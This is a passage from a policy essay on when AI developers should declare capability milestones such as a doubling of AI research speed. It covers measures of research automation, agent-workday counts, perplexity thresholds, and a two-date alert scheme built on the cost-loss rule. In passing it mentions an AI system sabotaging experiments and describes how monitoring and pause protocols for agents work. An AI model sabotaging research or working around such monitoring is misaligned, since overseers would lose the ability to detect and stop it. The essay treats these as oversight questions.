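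But the other way to reach the Critical level requires attacks "of all severity levels" on many hardened systems, and Johnston acknowledged it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the level. In August it still classified GPT-5.6 Sol as High.

A provisional declaration in July would have let OpenAI tighten its controls without first settling what "all severity levels" means. OpenAI paused some training anyway because of the attack, so the lack of a declaration may have made little difference. The case for a provisional declaration is stronger when there is no such obvious warning.

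A capability label also has to trigger safeguards. In February, critics complained that OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without adding the protections against misaligned behaviour that they thought this level required. OpenAI replied that those protections were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

### Measures that move early

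A company could provisionally declare a milestone in AI research automation based on leading indicators. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automation and its effects. Four concern oversight, such as whether people would notice an AI system sabotaging an experiment, and give little indication of when a milestone is crossed. The table sorts the other ten by when they would probably change.

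| When it would move | Measure | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI does the work | Tests of AI on research tasks | Whether the ability carries over to messy, real projects |
| Before AI does the work | Comparisons of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Whether the company will use AI in the same way |
| As the company hands work over | Lists of what AI may do without approval | Whether staff follow the rules or approve requests without looking |
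| As the company hands work over | Staff surveys, time records and the use of AI in major decisions | Whether research as a whole goes faster |
| As the company hands work over | Share of compute spent on running AI internally | Whether automation or a change in customer demand moved the share |
| After the work has changed | Headcount, and compute's share of research spending | Whether automation, funding or chip prices caused the change |
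| After the work has changed | Yearly gains in compute efficiency | Whether AI caused the gains |

Chan and colleagues call only the tests and team comparisons leading indicators, and many of the others lagging. The finer ordering here is a judgement. For example, a company might let AI launch training runs long after staff have begun relying on it for everything else.

Comparing teams of people and AI with AI working alone could provide a particularly clear warning. As long as the teams do better, people are still contributing something. If that advantage disappears on a wide range of research tasks, the company could automate much more of its research than it has so far. These comparisons are expensive, though, because skilled people must spend days on test tasks, and the results depend on which people take part.

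Research headcount can rise before it falls. If AI makes each researcher more productive, a company may hire more of them until it can automate the last tasks that need a person. Someone waiting for research teams to shrink as a signal would then see them grow for most of the transition.

Those last tasks create a problem for any measure based on the share of work that AI does. Suppose AI does its share almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. Going from no automation to 10% makes research only 1.1 times as fast. Going from 80% to 90% doubles its speed, from five times the original to ten. Both are ten-point increases in the measure, so a small increase late in automation can speed up research far more than a larger one early on.

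### Anthropic's index and OpenAI's agent-workdays

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings.

The increase shows that Anthropic delegated much more work in six months, but it does not show how much faster the research went. If people keep leading 100 units of work and Claude adds 35 that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude's share is 35/135, or 26%, and the total grows by 35%. If Claude instead takes over 26 of the original 100 units, its share is the same but the total does not grow.

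The index could even fall when research speeds up. If Claude also helped people double the work they lead, from 100 units to 200, its share would drop from 26% to 15%. To show whether AI is speeding up its research, a company therefore has to publish the amount of work alongside the share. It also needs some measure of the work's value, since 35 units of minor experiments might add little.

A RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, suggests that governments should rethink any plans that assume slow progress once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. If Anthropic's index kept rising by about four points a month, it would pass 50% in early 2027. RAND's trigger and Anthropic's index may not measure the same thing, however, and RAND did not derive the 50% from evidence about when research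 speeds up. (Language models wrote most of the RAND report's text, under human direction.)

OpenAI counts effort instead. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The article describes this as more than three days of research output per human day, but OpenAI's own phrase is workdays "of effort", and an agent can put in a day of effort without producing anything useful.

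Redwood Research's formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI would have 4.1 times its human labour, which gives a progress multiplier of about 1.8. If it were worth a quarter as much, the multiplier would be about 1.25. The lower figure may be more accurate, because more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and researchers handed over very little high-level planning.

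Agent use varied widely among OpenAI's researchers. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. OpenAI's average could therefore rise because a few enthusiasts ran more agents, without much change in how most of the organisation works.

### A warning from perplexity

Perplexity, the measure of text prediction that OpenAI wants developers to share, would be easier to compare over time. In November, Pachocki published OpenAI's internal measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), even though they would help competitors. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the figures as log-perplexity, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematics problems the company had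 been giving them. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

A company could set an alert at 0.70 before any model reached it. But perplexity would have been a poor guide to the last few years. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Models improved enormously in that time through reasoning and other post-training. Anyone watching only perplexity would have missed the acceleration that Epoch AI dates to April 2024.

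Perplexity has been falling again since GPT-5.3, so it may be more useful now. But the window from 0.70 to 0.68 is a guess. thezvi quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it, but thezvi doubts this.

*OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (IBTimes Australia, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Pachocki's proposal for a shared limit doesn't specify what improvement in monitoring would let developers cross it, how to measure that improvement or who would verify it.

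### Letting forecasts count

Climate scientists face a similar delay. Under the Paris Agreement, countries aim to limit global warming to 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels. One hot year isn't enough to show that the world has passed that mark, so scientists commonly average 20 years of temperatures and assign the result to the middle of the period. The world could therefore pass 1.5 °C ten years before scientists could confirm it with this average.

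In *Approaching 1.5 °C* (2023), the climate scientist Richard Betts and colleagues propose filling in the missing decade with a forecast:

current warming = ½ × (average of the last ten years + projected average of the next ten)

Because half of the 20-year average comes from observations, an error in the forecast shifts the average by only half as much. If the next decade turns out 0.1 °C cooler than projected, the average is 0.05 °C too high. At a warming rate of 0.2 °C a decade, the declared date is then about two and a half years too early, which is still much better than waiting ten years for the data.

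A company could use the same method for the pace of AI progress, with six observed months and six projected ones. If its models had improved at double speed for six months and it expected this to continue, it could declare a doubling without waiting the full year. If the pace then fell back to normal, the year's average would be only 1.5 times the old pace, and the declaration would be a false alarm.

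The method needs a forecast that adds information. Climate scientists can project ten years ahead fairly well because the oceans warm slowly and most of the greenhouse gases already in the air will stay there. But an analyst who only extends the latest AI trend assumes that the speedup will last, which is still in doubt.

AI companies have better evidence than outsiders about the next few months because they already know some of what outsiders would have to forecast. They know which models have finished training, how those models score and how much compute they have ordered. They can also forecast some results before a large training run. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company used much smaller runs to predict the model's final loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts text.

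For a threshold like Anthropic's, which already covers an expected doubling, a rule like the one for 1.5 °C would at least set how much of the case could depend on a forecast. The company would also have to publish its projection, so reviewers could check it and the company could later compare it with the result.

### Two dates for one milestone

A company that acts early needs less evidence than a historian who wants an accurate date. One solution is to give each milestone two dates: the date of an early alert, which triggers steps the company can reverse, and a confirmed date for the record, which may come months later.

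The cost-loss rule, which comes from weather forecasting, explains why one standard can't serve both purposes. A precaution costs C whether or not the danger is real. If it is real, the precaution avoids a loss of L. With a probability p that the danger is real, the average loss avoided is p × L, so the precaution is worth taking when

p > C / L

If protecting a $20,000 crop from frost costs $1,000, a fruit grower should do it whenever the chance of frost is above 5%.

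Entering a date in a permanent record calls for a slightly different calculation. If the record-keeper declares now, there is a probability of 1 − p that the entry is wrong, at a cost of W. If the record-keeper waits, there is a probability of p that a correct entry comes late, at a cost of D. Declaring now is better when

p > W / (W + D)

A historian loses little by waiting, so D is small and the required probability is high.

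OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors. If a company monitored all its research this way, using the same compute budget, it would have 1/1.2, or 83%, of its research compute left. Under Redwood Research's formula, its algorithms would improve about 8% more slowly. A complete halt would lose roughly 12 times as much algorithmic progress per month.

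In the next table, monitoring costs 1 unit. The losses are invented, and the figure for a halt is the loss it would avoid beyond what monitoring avoids.

| Decision | Costs and losses | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Start closer monitoring | Costs 1, avoids a loss of 20 | 5% |
| Halt development | Costs 12, avoids a further loss of 24 | 50% |
| Enter the date in the record | A wrong entry costs 9, a late one costs 1 | 90% |

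In the earlier recession model, the probability of a recession rose to 6%, 19%, 40%, 64% and 81% over five weak months, and two more such months would raise it to 89% and 93%. A company with the same kind of evidence about an AI milestone would start monitoring after the first month, halt after the fourth and record the date after the seventh.

A single standard of 90% would delay the monitoring by six months. A single standard of 5% would halt development when the average loss avoided was only about a tenth of the cost, and most of the dates in the record would be wrong. A single standard of 50% would suit the decision to halt, but it would still start the monitoring three months late and fill the record with doubtful dates.

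Reversible steps include tighter access to a model, more monitoring, outside testing and a delayed release. All of them have drawbacks, and a company can't recover the time it loses, but it can end them if the alert proves wrong. By contrast, nobody can recall a model's weights once others have downloaded them.

OpenAI already uses a version of this system for individual agents. When its monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. After pausing it, they can investigate for as long as they need.

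The same approach could have worked for Anthropic's speedup. In April 2026 the company's evidence of a steeper trend was too weak for the record, but it could have justified an alert with a review every three months. An alert in April would have come seven months before METR found that the pace had roughly doubled. At double the pace, seven months brings as much progress as 14 months did before.

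### The price of false alarms

If a company issues an alert whenever the probability passes 5%, most of its alerts may be false. The cost-loss rule accepts this because each precaution is cheap compared with the loss it might avoid. But people may ignore the next alert if the last few came to nothing. If each false alarm does damage K to a company's credibility, the rule becomes

p > (C + K) / (L + K)

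With C at 1, L at 20 and K at 2, the threshold rises from 5% to about 14%, so a modest loss of trust can justify waiting for much more evidence.

Companies can reduce that damage by explaining what an alert means. If a company announces a 10% chance that AI has doubled its pace and says what would change its estimate, people have less reason to feel misled if the doubling turns out not to have happened. Sahm gave a similar warning in July 2024, before her rule signalled a recession that never came. A public review date also helps, because people gradually stop noticing an alert that nobody withdraws.

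Customers bear some of the burden too. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may wrongly flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, the user may then have to review the action before the model continues. If a program is using Astra through OpenAI's API, the task will stop. That could be a serious nuisance for a company that relies on agents to run long tasks overnight.

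The biggest drawback of acting early is probably lost time. OpenAI stopped some reinforcement-learning training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and held back its largest planned run until August 28. It did so in response to both the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra, so these figures don't show how much delay the provisional declaration caused by itself. After a further pause in September, OpenAI wrote that it had acted "at a real competitive cost" without knowing whether other companies held themselves to similar standards.

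This competitive cost pushes companies to wait too long. A company pays the full cost of its precautions, but other people would suffer much of the harm from a disaster. If the company would bear only a quarter of the loss that monitoring could avoid, it would count that loss as 5 instead of 20 and wait until the probability reached 20%, although acting at 5% would be better for society.

Shared standards could narrow this gap. If every leading developer had to take the same precautions after the same alert, none would lose ground to the others, so each would have less to lose by acting. This is a good argument for the common measurements that OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for. The argument is weaker if one important developer refuses to join, because the others would still fear falling behind.

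### What carries over from the NBER

AI companies and their reviewers could adopt several of the NBER committee's practices. The committee distinguishes the month a recession began from the day it announces the recession. It publishes its reasons, and it has been willing to say that the evidence is not yet good enough. A reviewer could also adapt the committee's usual test by asking whether a speedup would still count if the next model fell back to the old trend, and wait if the answer was no.

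The committee also has a long list of earlier episodes to compare a new one with, which nobody has for AI. There are perhaps two candidate episodes in the pace of AI progress, the bend of 2024 and Anthropic's speedup since October 2025, and analysts still disagree about the size and cause of both. No one can calculate how often a bend of a given size turns out to be temporary, so the probabilities in the cost-loss rule have to come from judgement.

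Companies could test that judgement on questions that resolve more often. Before each release, for example, staff and outside forecasters could estimate the new model's capability score and the chance that a provisional designation will be confirmed within three months. After a few years, their record would show whose probabilities were reliable, though it would be only indirect evidence of how well they would judge a rare event such as a doubling of the pace.

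The NBER committee also works with public employment and output figures, which government agencies collect, so anyone can check its reasoning against them. But AI developers hold most of the data on research automation themselves. Chan and colleagues warn that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. They recommend confidential reporting to governments, possibly published as industry-wide totals, and outside organisations that run the same surveys at every company. Sarma and colleagues expect companies to be reluctant to share such figures unless their competitors do too.

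An NBER announcement obliges nobody to act, so if the committee took another six months over a date, no company would save money and no government programme would start late. But an AI developer that declares that its own threshold has been crossed may have to halt development or spend heavily on security. The developer supplies the evidence, makes the decision and bears the consequences, which gives it a reason to doubt every sign that the threshold has been crossed.

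The two-date scheme could separate these roles. An outside body could compute the early alert from a published formula, as anyone can with the Sahm rule, so that the company could not delay it by prolonging the debate. A committee with no power over the company's duties could then take its time setting the confirmed date. Companies might game a fixed formula, for instance by choosing which models to submit for testing, so the outside body would need access to unreleased models. The formula could also fail in unfamiliar conditions, as the Sahm rule did in 2024. A company should therefore be able to challenge an alert, but should keep the precautions in place until the outside body rules.
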